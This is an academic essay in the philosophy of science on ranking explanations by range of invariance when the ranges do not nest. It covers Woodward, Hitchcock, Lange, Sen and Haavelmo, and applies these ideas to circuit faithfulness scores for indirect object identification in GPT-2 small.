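# Ranking Explanations Whose Ranges of Invariance Do Not Nest, with Application to Neural Network Circuits

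## Invariance, explanatory depth and circuits

Philosophers of science use the term "explanatory depth" for one respect in which explanations can be better or worse. On an influential account that James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock developed around 2000, a causal explanation rests on a generalization, such as a rule connecting a plant's height to the water it gets, and the explanation is deeper when the generalization holds under a wider range of changes. This lets us rank two explanations when one range contains the other, but not, at least without further argument, when each generalization holds somewhere the other breaks down. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have recently found pairs of explanations like this.

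The account grew out of dissatisfaction with the view that every successful explanation must appeal to a law, which Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, say dominated the second half of the twentieth century. Biologists and economists regularly explain things with generalizations that have exceptions, or that hold only for a while and in some places. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, had already proposed a replacement, on which the generalization need only be stable under certain sorts of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) treats this "interventionist" account as one of three main ones, alongside accounts built on mechanisms and Michael Strevens's kairetic account, which reduces a causal story to the factors that made a difference.

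### Interventions and invariance

An intervention is a change to a variable X that affects an outcome Y, if at all, only through X. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, spells this out in four conditions. The intervention must be the sole source of the change in X. The generalization under test must predict that Y will change as a result. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y.

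A barometer shows why the conditions matter. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on storms, so low readings and storms are correlated. Lowering the air pressure to lower the reading wouldn't test whether the reading causes storms, because the pressure affects the weather independently of the reading. In the experiment Woodward recommends, a random number generator picks a high or low reading, and the experimenter moves the dial there and nails it in place. Storms then occur regardless of the reading, and the correlation disappears.

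A generalization is invariant under a change if it would still hold if the change happened. The set of all such changes is its range of invariance. Some are changes to the variables in the generalization, and the rest are changes to the background, meaning everything the generalization leaves out. Woodward gives priority to changes in the variables, because almost any generalization, however accidental, holds under many background changes. Suppose that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day in 1999 were dimes. That would have been true wherever Mars was. But putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime, so the generalization cannot be used to explain why a given coin is a dime.

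### What-if questions and depth

To explain an outcome, on this account, is to show what it depends on, and someone who knows what it depends on can say how it would have turned out had things been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use a simple rule for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown sources of error. If a₁ is two centimetres per litre, the rule implies that three more litres over the season would have made the plant six centimetres taller. If that is correct, a gardener can use the rule to answer a what-if question, and the rule explains, in a small way, why the plant is as tall as it is.

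Its range is narrow, though. Pouring a huge amount of water onto the plant on the last day of the season will not make it shoot up. Using a high-pressure hose does not count as an intervention on the amount of water at all, because the jet also damages the plant and so affects its height by a second route. Hitchcock and Woodward think it matters little how one classifies such cases. Either way, a rule with a separate variable for each week's water could improve on this one, and a theory of the physiology of growth could go further. Such a theory would presumably still hold where the straight-line rule fails. It would give a deeper explanation because a botanist could use it to answer more what-if questions correctly.

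Often one generalization holds under a wider range of changes than another because it turns a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of fall relates the height from which an object drops to the time it takes to land, and it holds near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they still hold if those change. Hitchcock and Woodward call this perhaps the most fundamental way for one generalization to explain more deeply than another. They also concede that depth has more than one dimension. A rough rule fitted directly to data can be more accurate within its narrow range than a deep theory.

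On this account, a generalization must meet a threshold to explain anything: it must be invariant under at least some interventions on its own variables. The barometer correlation falls below this threshold, and generalizations above it vary in depth. Being right for a few values is not always enough to meet it. Hitchcock and Woodward modify Galileo's law by adding a term that equals zero only at a handful of chosen heights. The modified law is right at those heights and wrong elsewhere, and they deny that it explains anything. They suggest requiring that an explanatory generalization hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, so that its range cannot consist of scattered points.

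### Circuits and how to test them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, represent such a network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process information at a single position. Edges run from each node to later ones, and a node's input is the sum of what arrives along its edges. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 32,491 edges.

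A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given task. A commonly studied task is indirect object identification. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure this behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

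To find out whether a circuit is enough for the task, they ablate everything else. Ablation means replacing a component's activation, the numbers it passes on, with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. Hanna and colleagues take the values from a corrupted prompt, in which a third name stands in for the second "John", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and keep the output of every node. Then they run it on the original prompt, with a difference: edges inside the circuit carry the current output of the node they come from, and edges outside carry the output from the corrupted run. If z is a node's current output and z′ its corrupted one, the input to any later node is

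Σ [ i × z + (1 − i) × z′ ]

with the sum taken over the edges that lead into it, and with i equal to 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary run, and with none it is a run on the corrupted prompt. In between, a node inside the circuit may itself receive partly corrupted input, so the damage from one wrongly omitted edge can spread.

Ablating an edge fits the definition of an intervention well. The experimenter sets the edge's value from outside, as the nail sets the barometer, and any effect on the model's output has to pass through that edge. There is less agreement about which replacement value to use, and the choice can affect the result.

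Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, which is the model with everything ablated. Say the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 3.4. The circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3 points that separate the full model from the empty circuit, so its faithfulness is 0.8.

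The score can go above 1 or below 0. Some components of a model lower the logit difference, and a circuit that omits them might reach 4.6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.7 does worse than the empty circuit and gets −0.1. When the full model barely outperforms the empty circuit, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which can make the score extreme. The 817 scores that Rai and colleagues report run from −0.85 to 2.49, and 125 of them lie outside the interval from 0 to 1. The highest comes from prompts about coloured boxes, on which one of their models scores nearly the same intact as fully ablated. A higher score is therefore not always better, since a circuit at 1.2 is as far from the full model's behaviour as a circuit at 0.8.

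### The generalization behind a circuit

Someone who offers a circuit as an explanation asserts the generalization that a particular subgraph reproduces the model's behaviour on certain prompts under certain ablations. Its range of invariance is therefore a set of pairs, each made up of a prompt and an intervention. A circuit might pass on one prompt family (a set of prompts built to one pattern) when averages replace the missing activations, but fail on the same family when zeros replace them. The range also depends on what score counts as reproducing the behaviour. Rai and colleagues put the usual requirement at 80 per cent or more of the full model's performance, and Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85 per cent.

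The two coordinates contribute differently to the explanation. Ablating the rest of the network is much like changing background conditions. If the circuit passes, the rest could vary in that way without much effect on the task, but stability under background changes is not enough to meet Woodward's threshold. Varying the prompts provides most of the answers to what-if questions. If Mary and John are swapped throughout the sentence, the model's output changes from "Mary" to "John". If the circuit is faithful on such sentences, its output changes too, and a researcher can use it to work out what the model would have produced had the names been different. To say why, the researcher also has to interpret what each part of the circuit does.

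### Changes to one system and application to others

Whether the same circuit account also fits another model is a separate question. Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish a generalization's range of invariance from its scope, which is the range of different systems it applies to, and they hold that wider scope does not by itself make an explanation deeper. In their example, one neural circuit occurs in animals as different as snails and humans, and another occurs in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the widespread circuit have much greater scope, but if they hold under exactly the same interventions on neural structure as generalizations about the rare one, Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to think they provide deeper explanations. Philip Kitcher, whose view they are criticizing, would apparently disagree, because he thinks explanations improve as one pattern of derivation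 covers more phenomena.

Woodward considers a version of Hooke's law that gives the force exerted by one particular sort of spring. He argues that finding many other springs that obey it would not help us understand this sort any better. Scope depends on which systems actually exist, whereas invariance depends on what would happen under hypothetical changes. We also can't convert scope into invariance by treating a copper spring as an altered plastic one, because there may be no well-defined way of changing one into the other.

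The distinction between range of invariance and scope applies fairly cleanly to language models. Changing a word in GPT-2 small's prompt while keeping its weights fixed is a change to the same system, so a circuit that fails on the new prompt has a narrower range of invariance than one that passes, other things equal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that Rai and colleagues also examined, has about a million edges, and no change of prompt or activation turns GPT-2 small into it. Extending the account to Llama would therefore widen its scope. Although each prompt starts a new run, two runs are not as separate as two springs, because the same weights produce both. An experimenter can change the text and leave the network exactly as it was, but can't replace a spring's plastic with copper and still have the same spring.

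### Two circuits for one task

Rai and colleagues report a case in which two circuits for indirect object identification come apart. One set of prompts has ordinary first names, as in the example with Mary and John. In the other set, Person X and Person Y go to the store, Person X gives a drink to "Person", and the right continuation is "Y". GPT-2 small is at least 98 per cent accurate on both, so neither set is simply too hard for it. For each set the researchers scored every edge by the effect of ablating it and built a circuit from the top 5 per cent. They then tested each circuit on both sets, with these results for faithfulness:

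| Circuit found on | Tested on names | Tested on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Letters | 0.65 | 0.90 |

By the usual standard of 0.8, each circuit passes on its own prompts and fails on the other set. The failures are partial, since even 0.62 is well above 0, and both circuits would pass on both sets if the standard were 0.6. A faster search method, which estimates the effect of each edge instead of ablating it, gave lower scores with the same crossing pattern. The name circuit scored 0.73 on names and 0.56 on letters, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names and 0.83 on letters. The table gives the clearer example, because the name circuit from the faster search falls below 0.8 even on its own prompts.

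With the standard held at 0.8 and the ablation method fixed, the name circuit's range includes the name prompts but not the letter prompts, and the reverse is true of the letter circuit's range. Both circuits belong to the same model and task, so they differ in invariance, not scope. If a wider range makes an explanation deeper, we still need to determine which of these two ranges is wider. On the strictest reading, which ranks generalizations only when one range contains the other, neither range is wider.

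## The view that only nested ranges can be ranked

Near the end of his 1997 paper, Woodward asks where the measure on a range of invariance comes from, if wider ranges make for deeper explanations. He doesn't give a general answer, but he points out that in many cases we don't need one, because one range is a proper subset of the other. Any "properly behaved" measure will then assign the larger size to the range that contains the other.

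The most cautious response to incomparable ranges is to leave the explanations unranked. On this view, one explanation is deeper than another only when its range contains the other's.

### Two pairs of nested ranges

Woodward's example in 1997 is a pair of models from a textbook on structural equations. In the first model, X₃ and X₄ influence each other, and each also has a separate cause:

X₃ = b₃₁X₁ + b₃₄X₄ + U

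X₄ = b₄₂X₂ + b₄₃X₃ + V

Solving these equations for X₃ and X₄ gives a second model, in which both depend only on X₁ and X₂. The two models imply the same statistics, so passive observation cannot distinguish them. Suppose the first describes the real causes. Both models then correctly predict the effects of changing X₁ or X₂. But if someone sets X₃ directly, X₄ changes by b₄₃ times the change in X₃, whereas the second model implies that X₄ will not change. The second model also fails if something alters b₃₄ alone, because all four of its coefficients have the denominator 1 − b₃₄b₄₃ and so change too. The first model holds wherever the second does, and in these further cases as well.

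In his 2000 paper Woodward makes the same comparison between two gas laws. For one mole of gas, with pressure P, volume V, temperature T and a constant R, they are:

ideal gas law: PV = RT

van der Waals equation: (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constant b reflects the space the molecules take up, and a reflects how strongly they attract one another. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.6 and b about 0.043, in units based on litres and atmospheres. At 350 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.149 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 1.145. In a half-litre container, they give 57 and 48, and the van der Waals figure is much closer to the true pressure. Woodward argues that, for a given gas, the van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in at least some conditions where molecular size and attraction matter. An engineer can use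 it to answer the what-if questions that the ideal gas law covers and further ones about dense gases.

### The inclusion order

Write R(G) for the range of a generalization G. The inclusion order puts H at least as high as G when R(G) ⊆ R(H), and strictly higher when R(H) also includes a change that R(G) lacks. It has most of the properties one wants from a ranking:

- It is reflexive, since every range contains itself.
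- It is transitive. If the range of general relativity contains that of Newton's theory of gravity, and Newton's contains that of Galileo's law of fall, then general relativity's contains Galileo's.
- It is antisymmetric, in that two ranges that contain each other are the same range. Two different generalizations can share a range, however, so strictly speaking this is an order on ranges, and generalizations with the same range tie.

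Inclusion can't rank every pair of generalizations. If one holds under changes 1 and 2 and another under changes 2 and 3, neither range contains the other. Woodward grants that inclusion "obviously yields only a partial ordering", and that for many pairs neither range will be a proper subset of the other. He adds that the comparisons are at best ordinal. If A's range lies inside B's and B's inside C's, then C is deepest, but we can't infer whether the step from B to C is bigger than the step from A to B, or whether any of the three ranges is large.

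Inclusion of ranges is also different from logical strength, though the two can look alike. The conjunction of Mendel's law of segregation and Galileo's law is logically stronger than Mendel's law alone, since it entails Mendel's law but isn't entailed by it. But as Woodward notes, the conjunction isn't invariant under a wider range of interventions. If anything its range is narrower, because the conjunction fails whenever either law does.

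### Why someone might stop at inclusion

The best argument for ranking only nested ranges seems to be that inclusion gives exactly the rankings that don't depend on a choice of measure. If R(G) lies inside R(H), no measure gives R(G) the larger size. A measure could still give them the same size by giving no weight to the extra changes, so Woodward's "properly behaved" has to rule that out. If neither range contains the other, there is a change that only G holds under and a change that only H holds under. A measure that puts most of its weight on the first change will favour G, and one that puts most of its weight on the second will favour H. The economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 definition of a measure, which Woodward takes up, permits both. So anyone who ranks such a pair has to defend one measure against others that rank it the opposite way.

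In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) argues that a ranking in ethics can have gaps and still be finished. He imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone could and still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He has then answered every question about the pair. The claims that Nineveh's loss is better, that the deaths are better, and that they are equally good are all incorrect. Sen says that anyone who insists one of these claims must be correct must give a reason, and that wanting decisions to be easier doesn't count as one.

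Choice is still possible when a ranking has gaps. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative beats. When neither of two options is at least as good as the other, there may be no optimal option, but there can still be maximal ones, and it is reasonable to choose any of them. A researcher with ten candidate circuits could therefore use the inclusion order to discard each circuit whose range lies strictly inside another's. How useful this is depends on how many circuits remain.

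### How often ranges nest

Quite possibly nearly all of them. Suppose there are n possible changes, and a fair coin decides, separately for each change and each of two generalizations, whether the generalization holds. Each change then falls into one of four equally likely groups: both hold, neither holds, only the first holds, or only the second does. The first range lies inside the second if no change falls into the "only the first" group, which has probability (3/4)ⁿ. The same goes for the reverse. Adding these counts the case of identical ranges twice, so we subtract its probability once:

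chance that one range contains the other = 2(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

For three changes this is about 72 per cent. For ten it is 11 per cent, and for twenty 0.6 per cent.

Real ranges are not random, and they nest more often than this, partly because neighbouring changes go together. A gas law that holds at 300 kelvin and at 400 will usually hold at 350, so whether it holds at one temperature is not independent of whether it holds at another. If two ranges start at the same point and extend in one direction only, they always nest. If they extend in d directions, and either range is equally likely to reach further in each direction, independently of the other directions, the chance that they nest is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, which is a half for two directions and about 6 per cent for five. Comparability therefore falls with the number of independent ways in which a generalization can fail, more than with the number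 of changes on the list.

Scientists also often build a new theory to reproduce the old one where the old one worked, which partly explains why the textbook examples nest so neatly. Ranges tend to nest, too, when one generalization is much better than the other. If one holds under each of twenty changes with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.3, again independently, the weaker one's range lies inside the stronger one's about 74 per cent of the time. If each holds with probability 0.9, one range contains the other 28 per cent of the time. This is a problem for the cautious view, because researchers most want to rank close rivals, whose ranges are less likely to nest.

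### Unranked, equal and unknown

Philosophers of value have an argument against treating an unranked pair as a tie. Joseph Raz described a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So they aren't equally good either. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a version about preferences goes back at least to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce credited one to Howard Raiffa.

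The same argument applies to ranges. Suppose one circuit passes on prompts about shops and offices, and another passes on prompts about schools and parks. A researcher adds a few edges to the first circuit, and it now also passes on prompts about hospitals. It ranks above its earlier version, but it still fails on prompts about schools, so it does not rank above the second circuit. If the two circuits had started with the same range, this improvement would have ranked the first above the second.

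Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, objects that the argument can't distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". Perhaps one career is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. The objection has some force for careers, because the premise that the improved legal career is not better rests on intuition. For ranges, the matching premise is a fact about sets, because a range without schools cannot contain one that has them. But this shows only that the inclusion order has real gaps. Someone who thinks depth depends on the size of a range will deny that these are gaps in depth. Chang herself holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Rival circuits might be on a par in that sense, but neither would then rank above the other.

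A ranking may also have a gap only because of ignorance. Sen calls a gap "tentative" when more information or thought might close it, and "assertive" when the gap is itself the conclusion. Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was bigger, faced a tentative gap, since one of them very likely was bigger. The gap between two circuits that nobody has tested on the same prompts is also tentative, because their ranges may turn out to nest.

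A finding that two ranges nest is always more provisional than a finding that they do not. To show that neither range contains the other, a researcher needs only one change under which G holds and H fails, and one under which H holds and G fails. If those two results are right, no later test can show that the ranges nest. To show that one range contains the other, she would have to check every change, or have a theory that covers the ones she didn't check.

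### Partial overlap and other dimensions of depth

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization might be more invariant than another. Most of them are forms of inclusion, or close to it. In the plainest case, one generalization holds under every intervention on X that its rival does, and under others too. A generalization that is less sensitive to how X gets its value, or to background conditions, usually has a wider range as well. They argue that in all the interesting cases, a generalization is less sensitive to its background because it includes former background conditions as variables, which is another item on the list. The list also includes their objection to scattered ranges.

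The remaining cases are greater accuracy within the same range, and ranges that overlap partly or not at all. Here they say it may be reasonable to prefer the generalization that is more accurate in the region of overlap, or the one whose range the actual values fall "more squarely within". For instance, if G holds when X decreases but hardly ever when X increases, and H holds in both directions, one might prefer H.

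A defender of the inclusion order can accept this as advice about which generalization to use in a given case, but it doesn't rank the generalizations themselves, because the advice changes with the case. Suppose one rule holds from 0 to 60 degrees and another from 40 to 100. At 45 degrees, the first rule has more room before its nearest limit, 15 degrees against 5. At 55 degrees, the second has more room, by the same margin. If two ranges don't overlap, at most one includes the actual values, so the two generalizations are not rival explanations of the same case.

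Hitchcock and Woodward concede that depth has more than one dimension. This supports the cautious view, because we should then expect some pairs of explanations to have no ranking. For example, they think old-fashioned institutional economics often describes firms more accurately than modern industrial organization theory but explains less. But the concession also casts doubt on some of the rankings based on inclusion. If accuracy counts towards depth, a generalization whose range includes another's might still not be deeper overall.

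### How much error to tolerate

The inclusion order usually can't compare ranges without taking accuracy into account, because most generalizations are only approximately right and their ranges depend on how much error we accept. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, is within 1 per cent of the correct value up to about 14 per cent of the speed of light. If we accept an error of only 0.01 per cent, its range ends at about 1.4 per cent of the speed of light.

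In that example the ordering is safe, because special relativity is at least as accurate at every speed and its range contains Newton's whatever the tolerance. The two circuits that Rai and colleagues found for indirect object identification are less well behaved. Given their faithfulness scores on names and letters (0.94 and 0.62 for the name circuit, 0.65 and 0.90 for the letter circuit), how they rank depends on the score one requires:

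| Required score | Name circuit passes on | Letter circuit passes on | Inclusion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | names, letters | names, letters | tie |
| 0.64 | names | names, letters | letter circuit higher |
| 0.80 | names | letters | unranked |
| 0.92 | names | neither | name circuit higher |

The same four numbers produce all four possible verdicts. I wouldn't put much weight on the second row, which relies on a gap of 0.03 between two scores, or on the last, where the letter circuit fails even on the prompts it came from. But 0.8 is a convention, so the verdict that these circuits are incomparable depends on that convention as well as on the circuits.

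H ranks at least as high as G at every tolerance if and only if H's error is no larger than G's under every change. If G is even slightly more accurate under any change, then at some tolerance between the two errors, G passes under that change and H fails.

By that test, even the ranges of the gas laws may not nest. When carbon dioxide is compressed at 350 kelvin, its pressure first drops below the ideal value because the molecules attract one another, then rises above it at high enough density because they take up room. At some volume in between, the two effects cancel and the ideal gas law is exactly right by coincidence. The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, and there is no reason to expect it to be exact at that volume. If it isn't, then under a strict enough tolerance the ideal gas law holds in a small region where the van der Waals equation fails, so the standard example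 of nested ranges is not nested. A defender of the view could exclude this region because it is separate from the rest of the ideal gas law's range, but that requires a further rule about which parts of a range matter.

### Lange's counterexamples

So far the list of possible changes has been fixed in advance. Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, shows that whether one range contains another depends on which changes are listed. He argues against the idea that a law of nature always has a wider range than an accidental truth, in the sense that the law's range contains the accident's. Suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. Had copper been an electrical insulator, the wires would have been useless, but they would still have been copper. Under this supposition, the accidental truth still holds, but the law that copper conducts electricity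 does not.

His other example also involves Bill Clinton's pocket, but this time Clinton has a policy of keeping only dimes in it. Suppose someone had asked him to pocket a quarter, and a body on Jupiter had accelerated last year with no net force acting on it. Newton's first law would then have been false, but Clinton would still have refused the quarter.

Woodward's account handles the wires example well. "All the wires on this table are copper" doesn't hold under interventions on its own variables, since moving a steel wire to the table won't turn it into copper. The generalization falls below the threshold for explaining anything, so there aren't two explanations to rank. The dimes example is harder, because Clinton's policy keeps the generalization true when someone offers him a quarter. But it does so because he refuses the quarter, and putting a quarter in his pocket wouldn't turn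 it into a dime.

A defender might also say that making copper an insulator is not an intervention, because an intervention requires a well-defined way of changing a variable, and it's unclear what changing copper's conductivity while leaving it copper would amount to. Lange admits that reasonable people disagree about such suppositions. Physical impossibility alone would not be a good reason to rule out the change, since Woodward allows that some of the what-if questions behind a good explanation have physically impossible antecedents. In any case, a defender of the inclusion order never claimed that laws and accidents always nest. Lange's cases refute that claim, but they are compatible with a partial order, which allows some ranges to be unranked relative to each other.

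Lange shows that stable sets of truths always nest, but this result is about sets, not single generalizations. A set is stable, roughly, if it includes whatever follows from it and all its members would still have been true under every supposition consistent with them. Suppose that S and T are both stable, but S has a member m that T lacks and T has a member n that S lacks. Consider the supposition that m or n had been false. It is consistent with S, because otherwise n would follow from S and so belong to it, and it is consistent with T by the same reasoning. Since S is stable, m would still have been true, so n would have been false. But since T is stable, n would still have been true. This is a contradiction, so one of the sets must contain the other.

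This gives a total order of stable sets, which Lange uses to make sense of degrees of physical necessity. This order won't help with rival explanations in biology or economics, or with circuits. Lange argues that no set containing an accidental truth is stable except, trivially, the set of all truths. Claims about how a particular plant grows or which edges a particular network uses are accidental by that standard.

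Woodward's examples still raise a problem for the cautious view. Checking whether one range includes another requires no measure, but it does require an agreed list of changes, and if the list is long enough, almost no pair of ranges will nest. For example, if carbon dioxide molecules had no size and did not attract one another, the ideal gas law would hold and the van der Waals equation, with carbon dioxide's actual values of a and b, would fail. Including that change would stop the two laws' ranges from nesting. Woodward avoids this by comparing the laws "for any given gas", which keeps the molecules as they are. That restriction is sensible, but it is a judgement about which changes to consider, and the ranking depends on it. Adding changes to the list can't make two incomparable ranges nest, because the changes that fall in only one of them remain on the list. It can only break ties or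 undo rankings, so two circuits whose ranges nest on five prompt families may no longer do so when a sixth is tested.

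## The view that ranges can be measured

Suppose one rule about a chemical reaction holds at every temperature from 0 to 100 degrees except between 37 and 38, and a rival rule holds only between 37 and 38. Neither range contains the other, so ordering ranges by inclusion doesn't rank the rules. Yet almost anyone would call the first range wider, since it covers 99 one-degree bands and the other covers one.

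A measure assigns each range a size, and never assigns a range a smaller size than one of its parts. Such a measure could produce this verdict. It would also make rankings more stable. When ranges are ranked by inclusion, one newly discovered change can undo a ranking. If ranges have sizes, the same discovery may add only a little to the smaller range, so the ranking would hold if the difference in size was large.

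### Degrees of autonomy

The idea of measuring ranges is older than the interventionist account. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asks why simple relations that fit past economic data often break down on new data. He compares them to the relation between the pressure on a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver could establish this relation accurately and use it to hold a chosen speed, but she would learn nothing from it about how the engine works, and it might fail if some part of the car changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction would still hold after such a change, and Haavelmo calls relations of this kind highly autonomous.

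To make this precise, he starts with a class Ω of possible structures of the economy, broad enough that one or another of them roughly fits any practically conceivable situation. He then assumes a measure m that gives Ω a positive size. If W is the set of structures in which a relation A holds, A is more autonomous the larger W is compared with Ω. We can write this as a ratio:

degree of autonomy of A = m(W) / m(Ω)

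With changes in place of structures, this is the share of all the changes under consideration that fall within a generalization's range of invariance.

Haavelmo doesn't specify m. He describes it as a measure of "size", or of "importance" or "credibility", and these can lead to different rankings. Suppose there are five possible structures, and that relation A holds in three of them and relation B in the other two. If we measure size by counting structures, A scores 0.6 and B 0.4. If economists think there is a 70 per cent chance that the economy has one of B's two structures, B scores 0.7 on credibility and A 0.3. Either relation could score higher on importance, depending on what the economists want to know.

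Credibility fits badly with explanatory depth, though it may look like the most objective of these. Haavelmo distinguishes autonomy from the persistence of a relation in actual observations, which depends on which changes happen to occur. If we weight changes by how often they occur, the throttle rule scores close to 1 for a well-maintained car that never leaves flat, dry roads, and would be nearly as deep as thermodynamics for that car.

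Some of Haavelmo's comparisons don't need a measure. He points out that a relation derived by combining two others is usually less autonomous than either and never more so. In his example, one relation connects the banks' interest rate to the growth of credit, and another connects the growth of credit to prices. The resulting relation between interest rates and prices holds only where both of these do, so it can't be more autonomous than either on any measure. Haavelmo offers no general method for comparing relations whose ranges don't nest in this way. He thinks that building systems of autonomous relations takes intuition and factual knowledge, and calls it "an art".

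### Measures from information theory

Philosophers of biology have more recently put numbers on causal relations with tools from information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no question would settle. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, define how specific a cause C is to an effect E as

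specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

where the hat means that someone sets C by an intervention. H(E) is the uncertainty about E when we know only how likely each intervention is. H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know which intervention took place. The difference is the amount of uncertainty that the intervention removes.

Woodward's example is a radio, whose tuning dial gives much finer control over what one hears than its on/off switch does. If the dial has eight equally likely positions, each with its own station, learning its position removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the station, so the dial scores 3 bits. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off scores 1. But if a listener leaves the dial on her favourite station 93 per cent of the time and on each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the dial scores only 0.56 bits, less than the switch. Griffiths and colleagues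 accept that the score depends on how often the cause takes each state, and argue that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over those states.

The distribution makes a large difference in one of their biological cases, which Weber (2016) examines in detail in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* Fruit fly cells can cut and rejoin the RNA from a gene called DSCAM in 38,016 ways, each producing a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues calculate a specificity of 0 for DNA, because they consider only the neurons in a fly's brain, which all have the same sequence. For splicing they calculate 15.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 38,016), assuming that every splice variant is equally common. Weber objects that this is unlikely in any real population, although the calculation is supposed to concern actual variation. He would compare only changes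 that natural processes could produce without disrupting the rest of the organism, and on that basis he defends the special place biologists give to DNA.

Specificity and the size of a range of invariance are different quantities, though. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, argues that the concept of specificity mixes two independent properties, roughly how closely the values of the cause pair off with the values of the effect, and how many values there are. A reliable on/off switch scores 1 bit, and so does a faulty dial with four positions and four stations if each position produces one of two neighbouring stations at random, because knowing the position reduces the uncertainty about the station from 2 bits to 1. In both cases, the score doesn't measure how far one can change things before a generalization about the radio stops holding.

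Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, also separates specificity from invariance and proposes two measures of invariance. Both start from how much an intervention that sets C to c raises the probability of an outcome e:

pointwise information = log₂ [ p(e | ĉ) / p(e) ]

For his first measure, Bourrat averages this quantity for each value of the cause and takes the standard deviation of those averages. He does the same for the effect, then takes the mean of the two standard deviations. The result is zero if all interventions are equally informative about the outcome and all outcomes are equally informative about the intervention. He treats a lower score as a sign of greater invariance.

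He applies the measure to two imaginary genes that affect hair, each with six variants. With gene G1, two variants produce straight hair, two wavy and two curly. With gene G2, one variant produces straight hair, two wavy, two curly and one kinky. If all six variants of a gene are equally likely, introducing G2's only variant for straight or kinky hair raises the probability of that hair type from 1/6 to 1, which is 2.58 bits of pointwise information. Introducing a variant for wavy or curly hair raises the probability of that type from 1/3 to 1, or 1.58 bits. A third of G2's variants therefore have a value of 2.58 and the rest have 1.58, and the standard deviation is 0.47. The calculation by hair type also gives 0.47, so that is G2's score. (Bourrat prints 0.91, but this doesn't follow from his formula.) Every value for G1 is 1.58, so its score is 0 and it is more invariant than G2.

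His second measure first divides each pointwise value by −log₂ p(e, c), where p(e, c) is the probability that the cause and effect occur together. G1 still scores 0, and G2 scores 0.18. That figure comes from his definition rather than the expanded formula he prints, which divides by zero whenever a cause fully determines its effect, as it does here.

Bourrat assumes throughout that all values of the cause are equally likely, and the ranking of the genes depends on this. Suppose instead that the first and last variants of each gene have probability 1/4 each and the four in between have 1/8 each. Each of G2's hair types then has probability 1/4, every pointwise value is 2 bits, and G2 scores 0. If G1's variants are paired in order, they now produce the three hair types with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8.

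| Quantity, in bits except for the ratio | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, variants equally likely | 1.58 | 1.92 |
| Bourrat's first measure, variants equally likely | 0 | 0.47 |
| Bourrat's second measure (a ratio), variants equally likely | 0 | 0.18 |
| Bourrat's first measure, unequal probabilities | 0.25 | 0 |

A more basic difficulty with using either measure to compare ranges is that one can calculate both without specifying any generalization whose range is in question. Bourrat imagines that the size of the place where people live, from hamlet to metropolis, fully determines which of five levels of happiness they report. Five sizes can be paired one to one with five levels in 120 ways, all of which score 0. In one of them, happiness rises with every step up in size. In others it rises over some steps and falls over others, so the generalization that bigger places make people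 happier holds only in part of the range. As Bourrat acknowledges, his measures can't detect this, because they ignore the order of the values. They measure how evenly causes pair with effects.

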